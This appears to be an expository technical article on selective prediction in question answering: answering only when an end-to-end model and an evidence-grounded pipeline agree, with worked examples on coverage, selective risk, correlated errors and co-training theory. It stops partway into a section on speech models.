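# Answering only when an end-to-end model and an evidence-grounded pipeline agree

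## Selective prediction and the two kinds of predictor

Selective prediction lets a question-answering system decline some questions, or abstain, so that it is more often right on those it answers. When it abstains, it either gives no answer or passes the question to a person or another system. The hard part is choosing which questions to decline. One approach is to answer every question with two different methods and release an answer only when the two results match.

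In an invented example, an analyst has a company's 240-page annual report and asks in which year the company's largest loan falls due. A language model that accepts very long inputs processes the whole file and outputs "2031". Separately, a search component picks out pages 88 and 143, and a language model that receives only those two pages also outputs "2031". The answers match, so the system replies "2031".

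Now suppose the whole-file model instead outputs "2029", the due date before the lender agreed to an extension. The two-page route still gives 2031, because page 143 describes the extension. The system abstains because the answers differ and comparing them doesn't show which one is right.

This is the simplest form of the agreement rule, in which the system answers if the two predictors' answers match and abstains otherwise. In the second scenario, the rule discards a correct answer. The rule can also let through a shared error, meaning the same wrong answer from both predictors. This could have happened if the search had missed page 143 and returned only an older passage, because both predictors could then have produced 2029. A match is therefore evidence of correctness but not proof, and the evidence is weaker the more often the predictors share errors.

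The whole-file model is an end-to-end model, a single model that maps the question and any raw input (a document or an image) directly to an answer, with no separate evidence step. If there is no raw input, the model gives a closed-book answer, based on what it learned in training.

The search-and-answer route is an evidence-grounded pipeline, which retrieves or extracts identifiable evidence and then answers from it. An analyst who doubts the answer can turn to pages 88 and 143 and look. Some pipelines have more stages. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built one for scientific claims. A language model first splits a claim into minimal conditions. A second model, which judges whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, then checks each condition against the evidence, and fixed rules turn the results into a verdict. (They call that whole pipeline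 "end-to-end", which is a different use of the term.)

A predictor's information pathway is the set of inputs and processing steps it uses to reach its answer. In the loan example, both pathways start from the same document and might use the same language model, but one includes a search step that selects two pages.

### Coverage and selective risk

The standard formalism has two parts. A predictor f maps a question x to an answer, and a selection function g maps the same question to 1 (answer) or 0 (abstain). On n test questions with known correct answers y, two numbers describe the result:

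coverage = (1/n) · Σ g(xᵢ)

selective risk = Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) · g(xᵢ) / Σ g(xᵢ)

Here ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is then the share of all questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of answered questions that it gets wrong. Selective accuracy is one minus selective risk. For the agreement rule, let f be the end-to-end model and h the pipeline; g(x) equals 1 exactly when f(x) and h(x) are the same answer. (With free text, deciding what counts as the same answer takes some work of its own.)

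Neither coverage nor selective risk means much alone, since a system that answers one easy question in a thousand can have a selective risk of zero. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the two usual ways of posing the problem: maximise coverage subject to a maximum selective risk, or minimise selective risk subject to a minimum coverage. Both assume that the system has an adjustable setting, usually a threshold on a confidence score. The system then answers only when the score reaches the threshold.

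A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots one for an image classifier that is wrong on about 29% of images when it must label them all. When it labels only the half it is most confident about, the error rate drops to about 6%. A perfect confidence score would rank every error below every correct label, keeping the risk at zero up to about 71% coverage.

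The agreement rule in its simplest form has no adjustable parameter, so it yields only one coverage and one selective risk. An operator cannot tune it to a target error rate, such as 2%.

### A ten-question example

The table lists ten invented questions in order of an end-to-end model's confidence in its answers, from highest to lowest. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk of a system that answers only that question and those above it. The last column shows whether a pipeline gave the same answer as the model.

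| Question | Model's answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Pipeline's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.1 | 0 | matches |
| 2 | right | 0.2 | 0 | matches |
| 3 | right | 0.3 | 0 | matches |
| 4 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.25 | differs |
| 5 | right | 0.5 | 0.20 | matches |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.17 | matches |
| 7 | right | 0.7 | 0.14 | differs |
| 8 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.25 | matches |
| 9 | right | 0.9 | 0.22 | differs |
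| 10 | wrong | 1.0 | 0.30 | differs |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. With ten questions, it is the average of the ten selective risks, here 0.153. If the three errors had come last, it would have been 0.065. Geifman and colleagues call the difference of 0.088 the excess AURC, the part that better ordering could remove.

AUROC measures only the ordering. It is the probability that a confidence signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Ties count as half, and chance is 0.5. Seven correct answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. Question 4, the confident error, accounts for four of the five misordered pairs.

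AUROC and risk-coverage measures can disagree about which system is better, because AUROC doesn't depend on the error rate. A model that gets seven questions in ten wrong can have the same AUROC as one that gets three in ten wrong. This problem disappears when the models are equally accurate. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, in this case, one model's ROC curve dominates the other's if and only if its risk-coverage curve does too.

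Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to errors at high confidence. With ten questions, an error on the most confident answer adds 29 times as much to the AURC as an error on the least confident. They propose dividing the number of released errors by all questions instead of by answered ones, which lowers that ratio to ten. Switching to their measure changed the ranking of confidence methods on five of six data sets.

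On the same ten questions, the agreement rule answers the six with matching answers and gets one wrong, for a coverage of 0.6 and a selective risk of 0.17. A confidence threshold that lets through the top six has the same coverage and risk, but answers a different set of questions. The agreement rule withholds the confident error on question 4 and releases the shared error on question 8, while the threshold does the reverse.

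The match signal's lower AUROC (0.69, against 0.76 for the confidence score) does not mean that agreement is the worse guide at this coverage. The match signal has only two values, so any two questions with the same value are tied. Reducing the confidence score to two values, "top six or not", lowers its AUROC to 0.69 as well.

Ties are an even bigger problem for AURC. The agreement rule's AURC here can range from 0.096 to 0.374, depending on the order in which a program lists the tied questions. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises an earlier implementation for treating each question with the same score as a separate step on the curve, which added considerable noise. For a plain match-or-mismatch signal, reporting coverage and selective risk together is more trustworthy.

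Calibration is a separate property, the match between stated confidence and the observed frequency of correct answers. Out of a hundred answers with a stated confidence of 0.9, about ninety should be right. Halving every confidence score would not change AURC or AUROC, because the answers would stay in the same order, but it would ruin the calibration.

### From Chow's reject option to deep networks

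Selective prediction began with machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow's 1957 paper, reprinted in Ashok Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), treated reading numerals on cheques and other business documents as a statistical decision in which the machine could also reject a character. Chow assigned a loss to each outcome, noting that misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine.

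Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), worked out how errors trade off against rejections. If a correct reading carries a penalty of 0, an error 1 and a rejection t, the best rule is to reject whenever the most probable character has a probability below 1 − t. For example, if the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of that for an error, the machine should reject anything it cannot identify with at least 80% probability. At the threshold set by t, rejecting a further 1% of characters lowers the error rate by t times 1%. Since t falls as the threshold rises, the first rejections remove the most errors, and removing the last few errors requires a great many rejections.

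The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. Nobody knows the true probability that a loan falls due in 2031 given 240 pages of text, so a practical system has to use a proxy.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analysed the trade-off between risk and coverage for noise-free problems, where a perfect classifier exists, and included an early method similar to the agreement rule. The system starts with a known set of candidate classifiers that includes one that is always right. It discards every candidate that makes a mistake on the training examples, then answers only when all the remaining candidates agree. It is never wrong, because the perfect classifier is never discarded and every answer must match its output. No other strategy with zero risk achieves higher coverage, and the optimal selection function does not come from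 thresholding a confidence score.

The result has strict conditions, though. With finitely many candidates, the share of rejected cases shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With infinitely many, the guarantee can be useless. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example with linear classifiers in which a learner can guarantee zero risk only by rejecting every case. Answering only when two question-answering systems agree follows the same logic, but it lacks the guarantee because neither system is known to be always right. The candidates in the theorem also all receive the same input, so they differ as classifiers but not in their evidence.

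Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought selective prediction to deep learning by returning to a confidence threshold. They used the highest output value of an already trained image classifier as its confidence score. The user sets a target error rate, and a search over a labelled sample finds a threshold that keeps the true error rate below the target with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the classifier still answered for 78% of the images at a 1% target. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. The same statistical bound could certify the error rate of an agreement rule, but it could not adjust the rule to meet a target, because the rule has only one operating point.

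### One model's confidence, or a second predictor

A developer can get the confidence score from a language model in several ways. One is to combine the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens, or small units of text, in its answer. Perplexity, which rises as those probabilities fall, is a common way to do this. The developer can also prompt the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. A third method, called self-consistency, is to have the model answer the same question many times with some randomness and use the share of runs that end in the most common answer as the score.

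One theoretical reason to expect repeated samples to beat token probability is that many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and self-consistency pools them, whereas perplexity scores each chain separately. Under idealised assumptions, *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that one component of the estimation error is never larger for self-consistency than for perplexity. However, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that the measured link between consistency and correctness was positive in all twelve settings but weak.

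All these scores come from one model and one set of inputs. If the whole-file model gives the old due date, it may do so in all twenty runs, with high token probabilities and a stated confidence of 95%. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that a model's own uncertainty misses such errors by construction. That is true of confident errors almost by definition, but it doesn't establish how many errors are confident. In the ten-question example, two of the three errors ranked near the bottom by the model's own confidence, where a threshold would catch them.

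The same paper's remedy is to have a second model score the first model's answer. In its example, the first model confidently outputs the wrong year, 1942, and the second assigns that token a low probability, which flags the answer as a likely error. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, apply similar reasoning to models that describe images. They use a separate model to measure how well a caption fits its image, on the hypothesis that a model with different internal representations is unlikely to score the first model's mistakes as a good fit. The simple form of the method worked rather poorly, and they suggest this is partly because a given similarity score does not mean the same thing for every kind of image. In both proposals, the second model receives no different evidence about the question and does not produce its own answer.

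An evidence-grounded pipeline can also abstain by itself. Abdaljalil and colleagues' pipeline abstains when the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly contradicts any critical condition. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) describes how to train a model to withhold its answer until it has sufficient evidence, using chains of evidence that grow step by step. But sufficient evidence can still be wrong. A page stating that the loan falls due in 2029 fully supports that answer, even if page 143 gives a different date. In biomedical question answering, *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) found that when documents were misleading, withholding the models' least confident answers lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points compared with answering every question.

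A second predictor that gets its information differently might help. The whole-file model does not depend on the search step, so a bad choice of pages cannot mislead it. The pipeline's answering model sees only two pages and is therefore unaffected by a stray date on one of the other 238. When their mistakes have separate causes, the two predictors will often give different wrong years, and the disagreement reveals an error that neither one's confidence would have revealed. If a date is wrong on every page of the report, however, both will repeat it, and comparing their answers will not reveal the error.

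## What a match says about correctness

The agreement rule releases an answer in two situations: both predictors are right, or both give the same wrong answer. If each question has exactly one correct answer, two right answers always match, so the accuracy of the released answers is

selective accuracy = P(both correct) / [P(both correct) + P(same wrong answer)]

The denominator is the probability of a match, which is the coverage. The predictors' individual accuracies do not appear in the formula. They limit how often both can be right but still allow a wide range, and most of this section is about what determines the value within that range.

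### Independent errors

Suppose an end-to-end model is right on 75% of a set of five-option questions and an evidence-grounded pipeline is right on 70%. If their errors are independent, the pipeline is right 70% of the time whether or not the model is right. Both are then right on 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of questions, and both are wrong on 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%.

Suppose also that wrong answers spread evenly over the four wrong options. When both the model and the pipeline are wrong, they choose the same option a quarter of the time, so matching errors make up 7.5% / 4 = 1.9% of questions. Coverage is 54.4%, and selective accuracy is 0.525 / 0.544, or 96.6%.

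For accuracies a and b and k options, the same steps give

selective accuracy = ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)]

Laplace derived this formula in 1820, in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, for two witnesses who both announce the same ticket from an urn of n tickets, with the witnesses' truthfulness in place of a and b. He observed that when n is very large, the announcement is almost certainly true, because two liars are unlikely to name the same ticket. He added that a mistaken witness is more likely to name a ticket that resembles the one drawn, and that the announcement is much less likely to be true if two lying witnesses could hear each other. Both caveats apply to question answering. In the loan example, the superseded due date is a wrong answer that closely resembles the right one.

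The same result can be calculated using odds. Without the pipeline's answer, the odds that the model is right are 3 to 1. The pipeline matches a right answer 70% of the time and a wrong one 7.5% of the time (30% divided by four). A match is therefore 9.3 times as likely when the model is right, which raises the odds to 28 to 1, or 96.6%. If the pipeline repeated the model's wrong answers as often as its right ones, a match would leave the odds at 3 to 1.

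### Related errors

In a second case, the two accuracies are unchanged but the predictors are not independent, and both are right on 60% of questions. The model alone is then right on 15% and the pipeline alone on 10%. Both fail on the remaining 15%, twice as many as under independence. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of these joint failures, shared errors make up 9% of all questions. Coverage is then 69%, and selective accuracy is 0.60 / 0.69, or 87.0%.

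The 60% figure is realistic for pairs of language models that answer the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated a baseline of about that size on HELM, a public collection of model test results.

Dependence raised coverage from 54.4% to 69% and lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 87.0%, so the error rate among released answers almost quadrupled. Someone who saw only the outputs would notice more matches and might well take that for an improvement.

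The example increased both the share of questions that both predictors get wrong and the chance that their wrong answers match. The second change caused most of the drop in selective accuracy. If joint failures had doubled to 15% of questions while the wrong answers still spread evenly, selective accuracy would have been 94.1%. Failing on the same hard questions therefore lowers selective accuracy only a little, provided the two predictors' wrong answers tend to differ.

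Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, built this distinction into a model of panels of language models. It has three inputs besides the size of the panel: the average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between the models' errors, and the chance s that a model, when wrong, gives the particular wrong answer that other erring models also favour. Each question has a difficulty, and the models err independently once the difficulty is fixed. The correlation arises because some questions are harder than others for every model. For two predictors of equal accuracy, Liu's formula for the probability of a shared error reduces to

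P(same wrong answer) = s² · [(1 − a)² + ρ · a(1 − a)]

An accuracy of 0.725, a correlation of 0.38 and an s of 0.77 give about 9%, the rate in the example above. Liu calls this quantity for a whole panel the shared-error floor, because no agreement signal can detect such errors.

On seven benchmarks, the formulas predicted the accuracy of a panel's most common answer with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. The panels combined different models and gave them no separate evidence. Using the formulas also requires measuring the accuracy and the correlation on questions with known answers, so an operator can't use them to work out accuracy from unlabelled outputs.

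### Correct answers withheld

On 1,000 questions, the end-to-end model alone would give 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. The table shows what happens when the system requires a match. Its last row repeats the independent case for questions with only two options.

| Case | Both right | Same wrong answer | Only model right | Only pipeline right | Wrong in different ways | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
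| Five options, independent errors | 525 | 19 | 225 | 175 | 56 | 96.6% |
| Five options, related errors | 600 | 90 | 150 | 100 | 60 | 87.0% |
| Yes/no, independent errors | 525 | 75 | 225 | 175 | 0 | 87.5% |

With independent errors and five options, the rule removes 231 of the model's 250 errors but also discards 225 of its right answers. The pipeline is right on 175 of those 231 errors, so one of the two predictors is right on 400 of the 456 questions that the system declines. The system could recover some of these by choosing one of the two answers after a mismatch, but that would let some errors back in.

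Related errors reduce this waste, with 250 correct answers withheld instead of 400. They do so only because the predictors have become more alike.

In the worst case, the pipeline is right only where the model is right and repeats all of the model's wrong answers. The model's accuracy can still be 75% and the pipeline's 70%. Matches then cover 95% of questions, but selective accuracy is 0.70 / 0.95, or 73.7%, which is below the model's 75% on all questions because the system withholds only right answers from the model. Checking against a second predictor helps only if that predictor is more likely to match the first when the first is right than when it is wrong.

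### The number of possible wrong answers

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two predictors that are both wrong always match. With the same accuracies and independence as before, coverage rises to 60% and selective accuracy falls to 87.5%, about as low as in the five-option case with strongly related errors. If the answer can be any integer from 0 to 999, independent predictors almost never make the same error, and selective accuracy exceeds 99.9%.

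This assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly, but in practice they tend to cluster. Some evidence suggests that the effect survives. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, with AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are integers from 0 to 999. With four options, the most common answer in a set of samples will almost always have at least a quarter of the total, even if the model guesses at random. Consistency and correctness were more strongly correlated on AIME in all six comparisons. However, the samples came from one model at a time, and the two tests differ in subject as well as answer format.

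Liu found that a whole panel of models gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options, but on only 3.0% in GPQA. Liu attributes the high figure to the multiple-choice format, which forces wrong answers to coincide. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPQA has fewer options and should force more of them to coincide. How strongly one particular wrong option attracts the models probably matters more than the number of options.

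### Why the agreement rate does not reveal accuracy

An operator cannot infer accuracy just by running both predictors on unlabelled questions and counting the matches. Suppose the two predictors are identical copies of the end-to-end model, with no randomness in their answers. They match on every question, so coverage is 100% and selective accuracy is 75%. Two such copies of a model that is right on 10% of questions also match every time, but their selective accuracy is 10%. An agreement rate of 100% is therefore compatible with any accuracy.

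Disagreement is more informative than agreement because when two answers differ, at least one must be wrong. The average of the two error rates is therefore at least half the disagreement rate. In the independent five-option case, a disagreement rate of 45.6% means that the average error rate is at least 22.8%, and the true average is 27.5%.

*Co-Validation* (Madani, Pennock and Flake, 2004) proves a sharper bound for yes/no classifiers trained by the same algorithm on independent samples. If the disagreement rate is d, the expected error rate lies between (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2 and (1 + √(1 − 2d))/2. A disagreement rate of 18%, for example, puts the expected error rate between 10% and 90%. Heavy disagreement can therefore show that a learner is poor, but a learner with little disagreement may still be wrong most of the time. The paper's extreme case is a learner that always outputs the same label,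 and so never disagrees with itself however often it is wrong.

The algebra shows exactly what information is missing. For yes/no questions, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), write the agreement rate as

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and e₁₂ is the rate at which both predictors err together. In the running example, this is 1 − 0.25 − 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.60. An operator who observes 0.60 has one equation with three unknowns.

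Assuming independence replaces e₁₂ with e₁e₂, but e₁ and e₂ are still unknown. Predictors with error rates of 10% and 37.5% would also agree on 60% of questions, but their matching answers would be right 93.8% of the time instead of 87.5%.

Adding a third predictor gives three pairwise agreement rates. If errors are independent and each predictor is better than chance, these rates determine all three error rates. (Without the better-than-chance condition, replacing every error rate by one minus itself would give the same agreement rates.) If the third predictor errs on 20% of questions, the pairwise agreement rates are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.62, and the only better-than-chance error rates consistent with them are 25%, 30% and 20%.

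Real errors are seldom independent, so Platanios and colleagues choose the error rates that fit the observed agreement with the least dependence between errors. Their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true rates on two data sets, but agreement rates can't guarantee that the least dependent solution is correct. For example, two identical copies of a flawed predictor always agree, as would two predictors that never err. Because the error-free explanation involves no dependence, the method would choose it and estimate that the copies never err.

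*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) identifies a deeper problem with methods of this kind, which estimate each predictor's errors relative to a hidden quantity that all the predictors track. The methods assume that this quantity is the truth, but the predictors' outputs cannot show whether it is. If an annual report gives the wrong due date on every page, careful predictors will converge on that date. Their occasional slips will look like independent errors around a correct answer, so the method would estimate how well each predictor reproduces the wrong date.

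### Co-training and conditional independence

The best theory of why agreement between different pathways could indicate correctness comes from work on learning with few labels. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) considers examples with two "views", each sufficient in principle to determine the label. For a web page, one view is the text on the page and the other is the text of the links pointing to it. The phrase "research interests" on the page suggests a faculty member's home page, and so does a link with the words "my advisor".

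Co-training starts with a few labelled examples and trains one classifier on each view. Each classifier then labels the unlabelled examples it is most confident about, and those go into the training set for both. Blum and Mitchell used this method to recognise course home pages among 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments. Starting from 12 labelled pages, co-training cut the error rate of the page-text classifier from 12.9% to 6.2%, and that of the link-text classifier from 12.4% to 11.6%. The error rate of the two combined fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. The classifiers used different evidence, not just different models, but the task was classification and the system answered every case.

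Their theoretical guarantee depends on conditional independence given the true label. Write X₁ and X₂ for the two views and Y for the label. For every pair of possible views u and v and every label y,

P(X₁ = u, X₂ = v | Y = y) = P(X₁ = u | Y = y) · P(X₂ = v | Y = y)

So once the label is known, one view gives no further information about the other. The views can still be strongly related overall, as long as the label accounts for the whole relationship.

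Under this condition, the mistakes of a weak classifier on the first view act as random noise for a learner that uses the second. A learner that tolerates random noise will average them out. Blum and Mitchell prove that such a learner can reach high accuracy with one weakly useful classifier and enough unlabelled data. They also remark that a result this strong is a reason to doubt the assumption. If the two views are identical, the unlabelled data may add nothing, as in the identical-copies problem.

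Even if the two systems' answers are independent given the true answer, their errors can be correlated, unlike those in the worked example. Suppose that half of a set of yes/no questions have the answer "yes". The model is right on 90% of those and 60% of the rest, and the pipeline on 90% and 50%, so their overall accuracies are still 75% and 70%. Because both lean towards "yes", they share more errors than they would if their errors were independent. Both are right on 55.5% of questions and both are wrong on 10.5%, which gives a selective accuracy of 84.1% instead of 87.5%.

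In 2001, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, turned the intuition about agreement into a bound. Their classifiers can abstain, and the error rates count only the cases where a classifier gives a label. Let dᵢ be the rate at which the first classifier gives some other label when the second gives label i. With conditional independence and unlimited unlabelled data, the first classifier's error rate on cases whose true label is i is at most

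dᵢ / (1 − 2dᵢ)

provided that dᵢ is below one half for every label. (With a finite sample, both parts of the fraction need a correction.) Two constant classifiers fail this proviso because they never output some of the labels.

The first step of the proof is to show that when the second classifier outputs i, the true label is i in at least a fraction 1 − 2dᵢ of cases. Among those cases, the first classifier errs at its usual rate for label i, because the two classifiers' outputs are independent given the true label. The disagreement rate dᵢ must therefore be at least (1 − 2dᵢ) times that error rate, and rearranging gives the bound.

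The second step fails without conditional independence. If the second classifier tends to be right on the same cases as the first, the cases where it outputs i are unusually easy, and the first classifier's error rate on them is too low. Two identical copies have dᵢ = 0 for every label, so the formula would give them an error rate of zero regardless of their accuracy.

Even when the condition holds, the bound is useful only for predictors that rarely disagree. A disagreement rate of 10% limits the error rate to 12.5%, and one of 25% limits it to 50%. The bound is 100% or more once the disagreement rate reaches one third, so it gives no information about the yes/no predictors in the worked example, which disagree on 40% of questions. The theorem also can't rule out a systematic swap of labels, because two classifiers that both exchange "yes" and "no" agree as often as two correct ones. A small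 labelled sample can show whether the labels are swapped.

Dasgupta and colleagues concede that conditional independence is at best approximately true in practice. It is false in the loan example because both predictors start from the same annual report. If the true answer is 2031 but the text given to one predictor contains an outdated "2029", the text given to the other is more likely to contain it too.

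*Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) showed that co-training can work under a much weaker condition. Roughly, whichever positive examples the two classifiers are already confident about, there must be enough others on which only one is confident, so that its labels can train the other. The views may be highly dependent. In one of the paper's examples, the second view is a copy of the first with one randomly chosen coordinate redrawn.

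However, to use the weaker condition, the proof must assume that the classifiers are never confident and wrong. This assumption is reasonable for some simple learning problems, but it rules out the confident mistakes that a question-answering system would use a second predictor to catch.

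## What makes two information pathways different

How independent two predictors' errors are depends largely on where the errors arise. Two predictors that fail at the same step for the same reason will tend to give the same wrong answer, even if one of them cites page numbers for it.

### Where errors enter

In the end-to-end pathway of the loan example, software converts the annual report into a form that the model accepts, and the model then generates an answer from it. The conversion can lose information. For example, a video model limited to 768 frames receives about one frame for every five seconds of an hour-long recording. When it generates the answer, the model can miss a detail in its input, such as one sentence on page 143. It can also output a date it learned in training, or it can guess. Guessing sometimes works well. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) describes a data set on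 which a model could recall almost no answers but was right more often than the retrieved evidence could explain, because it could eliminate alternatives.

A text pipeline has more steps. It typically splits documents into passages, searches for passages that resemble the question, reorders the results and gives the best few to a language model. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 types of error across these steps. In one example, splitting dropped needed context by cutting off the sentence that introduced an "online booking platform", so the pipeline replied that the platform was not specified. In another, retrieval failed because the question concerned two companies but every top-ranked passage was about one of them. In a third, the pipeline found the passage with one defendant's eight-year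 sentence, but reordering ranked it too low to pass on, so the pipeline named a defendant with a four-year sentence as having the longer one.

The answering model can also misread good evidence. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) sorted 100 failed answers from one pipeline by cause. The largest group had miscopied details such as commands, field names and version numbers. Another 24 answers were incomplete, and 19 failed because of retrieval.

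Pipelines for speech, scanned pages or video also have to turn their input into text, and later steps cannot recover whatever that transcription loses.

The last step of these pipelines is usually a language model, which can rely on memory or guess just as the end-to-end model can. Errors from memory or guessing are the ones the two pathways are most likely to share.

### Four kinds of difference

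Two predictors have different evidence when one receives information that the other does not. In the loan example, one receives the full annual report and the other receives the two retrieved pages.

Two pathways differ in representation when the predictors receive the same content in different forms, such as a recording and its transcript. A name transcribed incorrectly then affects only the predictor that uses the transcript.

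Different models may have learned different false facts, although language models from different developers share many errors. Two predictors use different reasoning procedures if, say, one generates a sum token by token and the other runs a program that adds the numbers.

The table classifies the common pairs. It leaves out the model because a builder can use the same model or different ones in any row.

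| Pair | Evidence seen | Representation | Reasoning procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answer / retrieved passages | nothing / a few passages | text in both | recall / search, then reading |
| Whole document / retrieved passages | everything / a few passages | full text / isolated excerpts | reading / search, then reading |
| Direct table answer / generated query | same table | table as text / typed columns | token by token / program |
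| Page images / retrieved text | same pages or fewer | pixels / characters | much the same |
| Speech model / transcription and language model | same recording | sound / transcript | much the same |
| Video model / clips or captions | sampled frames / selected clips or captioned footage | frames / frames or text | one pass / search or captioning first |

### Text: memory, whole documents and passages

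A closed-book answer and a retrieval-based answer differ most in the evidence behind them, because the closed-book model receives none. Pairing them is useful only where the model can answer many of the questions without retrieval, because closed-book accuracy caps the share of questions that the agreement rule can answer correctly. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found closed-book accuracy above 60% for every model it tested on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but generally low accuracy on two other standard sets. *From Crawled to Published* measured 67% on questions drawn from Wikipedia but close to zero on BrowseComp+, a set of difficult research questions, where an agreement rule with a closed-book predictor would therefore release almost no correct answers.

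In one experiment, the two pathways used separate evidence. A model in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) answered 83.7% of questions correctly without documents, about six percentage points more than with retrieved passages. It correctly gave "San Francisco 49ers" as Kaepernick's team from memory, but output "Not enough information" when retrieval missed the answer. Given three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. Its instructions were to answer only from the passages, and it followed them even when it could answer from memory.

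A whole-document model and a retrieval pipeline, as in the loan example, differ less because the retrieved passages come from the same document. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) ran each of its models, which were 2024 models such as GPT-4o, with both the full text and retrieved passages. The two predictions were identical on 63% of queries, and some of the identical predictions were wrong. Both predictions in each pair came from the same language model and source documents.

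The two routes can still differ with newer models because retrieval often fails. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) used questions that needed two to four facts from different news articles. A search that returned ten passages found at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

In a second test, both routes started from the same 11 scientific papers, and questions identified the relevant paper by an author's name or a few words of its title, which isolated passages often lack. All five models scored higher with the full papers, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. They declined 24–40% of the answerable questions with passages, compared with 13–18% with full papers. The test had only 38 answerable questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. If the pattern holds, many retrieval failures will reduce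 an agreement rule's coverage without adding shared errors, because a pipeline that declines to answer can't give the same wrong answer as the end-to-end model.

### Tables and page images

With tables, both predictors usually have the same evidence and differ mainly in their reasoning procedure. Pyo, Seok and Lee (2026), in *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering*, compared an end-to-end table model with a model that writes a short Python program and runs it on the table. One question asked for the average attendance at six gaming conventions. The end-to-end model got the correct total, 5,532, but divided it by six incorrectly, giving 918.67. The program computed the correct average, 922.

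*Table-r1* (2025) found that arithmetic was the most common source of error for models that reason in text, whereas generated programs had errors in syntax and logic. Database queries, usually written in SQL, are particularly likely to fail on untidy tables. Pyo and colleagues note that if a column mixes numbers with footnotes or symbols, the database may treat all of it as text and be unable to calculate with it. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 145 questions about real government data. The model scored 0.545 when it answered them with Python but only 0.241 with SQL, where it made more syntax errors and chose the wrong columns more often.

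A query can also select the right data and still return the wrong answer. In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026), the best model at retrieval found all the correct figures for 70% of questions, but no model got more than 16% of its answers fully right. Some of the gap came from formatting and aggregation, so a system that compares answers literally could report a mismatch even when both predictors found the right figures.

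An experiment on scanned documents separates the effect of representation from that of evidence more cleanly. In *Found but Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave a small vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) 16 retrieved page images per question. These included every page with relevant evidence for all but two of the 2,346 questions. The model still answered correctly only 35.0% of the questions whose evidence was one passage, and 15.3% of those whose evidence was split over two pages. Adding text extracted from the same pages by optical character recognition (OCR) raised the scores to 50.6% and 28.7%.

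The images already contained this text. Xia and colleagues recovered about nine tenths of the gain by cutting out the relevant blocks and appending them as extra images. Drawing red boxes around the blocks recovered none of it. Apparently the model could read the evidence but could not find it on 16 crowded pages.

OCR also loses information. The best OCR block preserved at least 90% of an evidence excerpt in only 53% of cases. On another benchmark, adding extracted text raised accuracy by 8.5 points when the evidence was text but lowered it by 4.6 points when it was a chart or figure, whose layout is lost in plain text.

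These results suggest that image and text readers miss different things, but they don't show how often the two make the same mistake. Xia and colleagues included the images in the text condition, so they never tested a text-only reader. The benefit of adding an exact text copy also shrank with model size. On single-passage questions, it fell from 36 points at 2 billion parameters to 23 points at 8 billion, so better image readers may gain less from also having the text.

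### Speech: the Cascade Equivalence study

A speech model accepts audio directly. In a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and a text-only language model answers from the transcript. The speech model also receives tone and emphasis, which the transcript lacks, so the two pathways look clearly different on a diagram.

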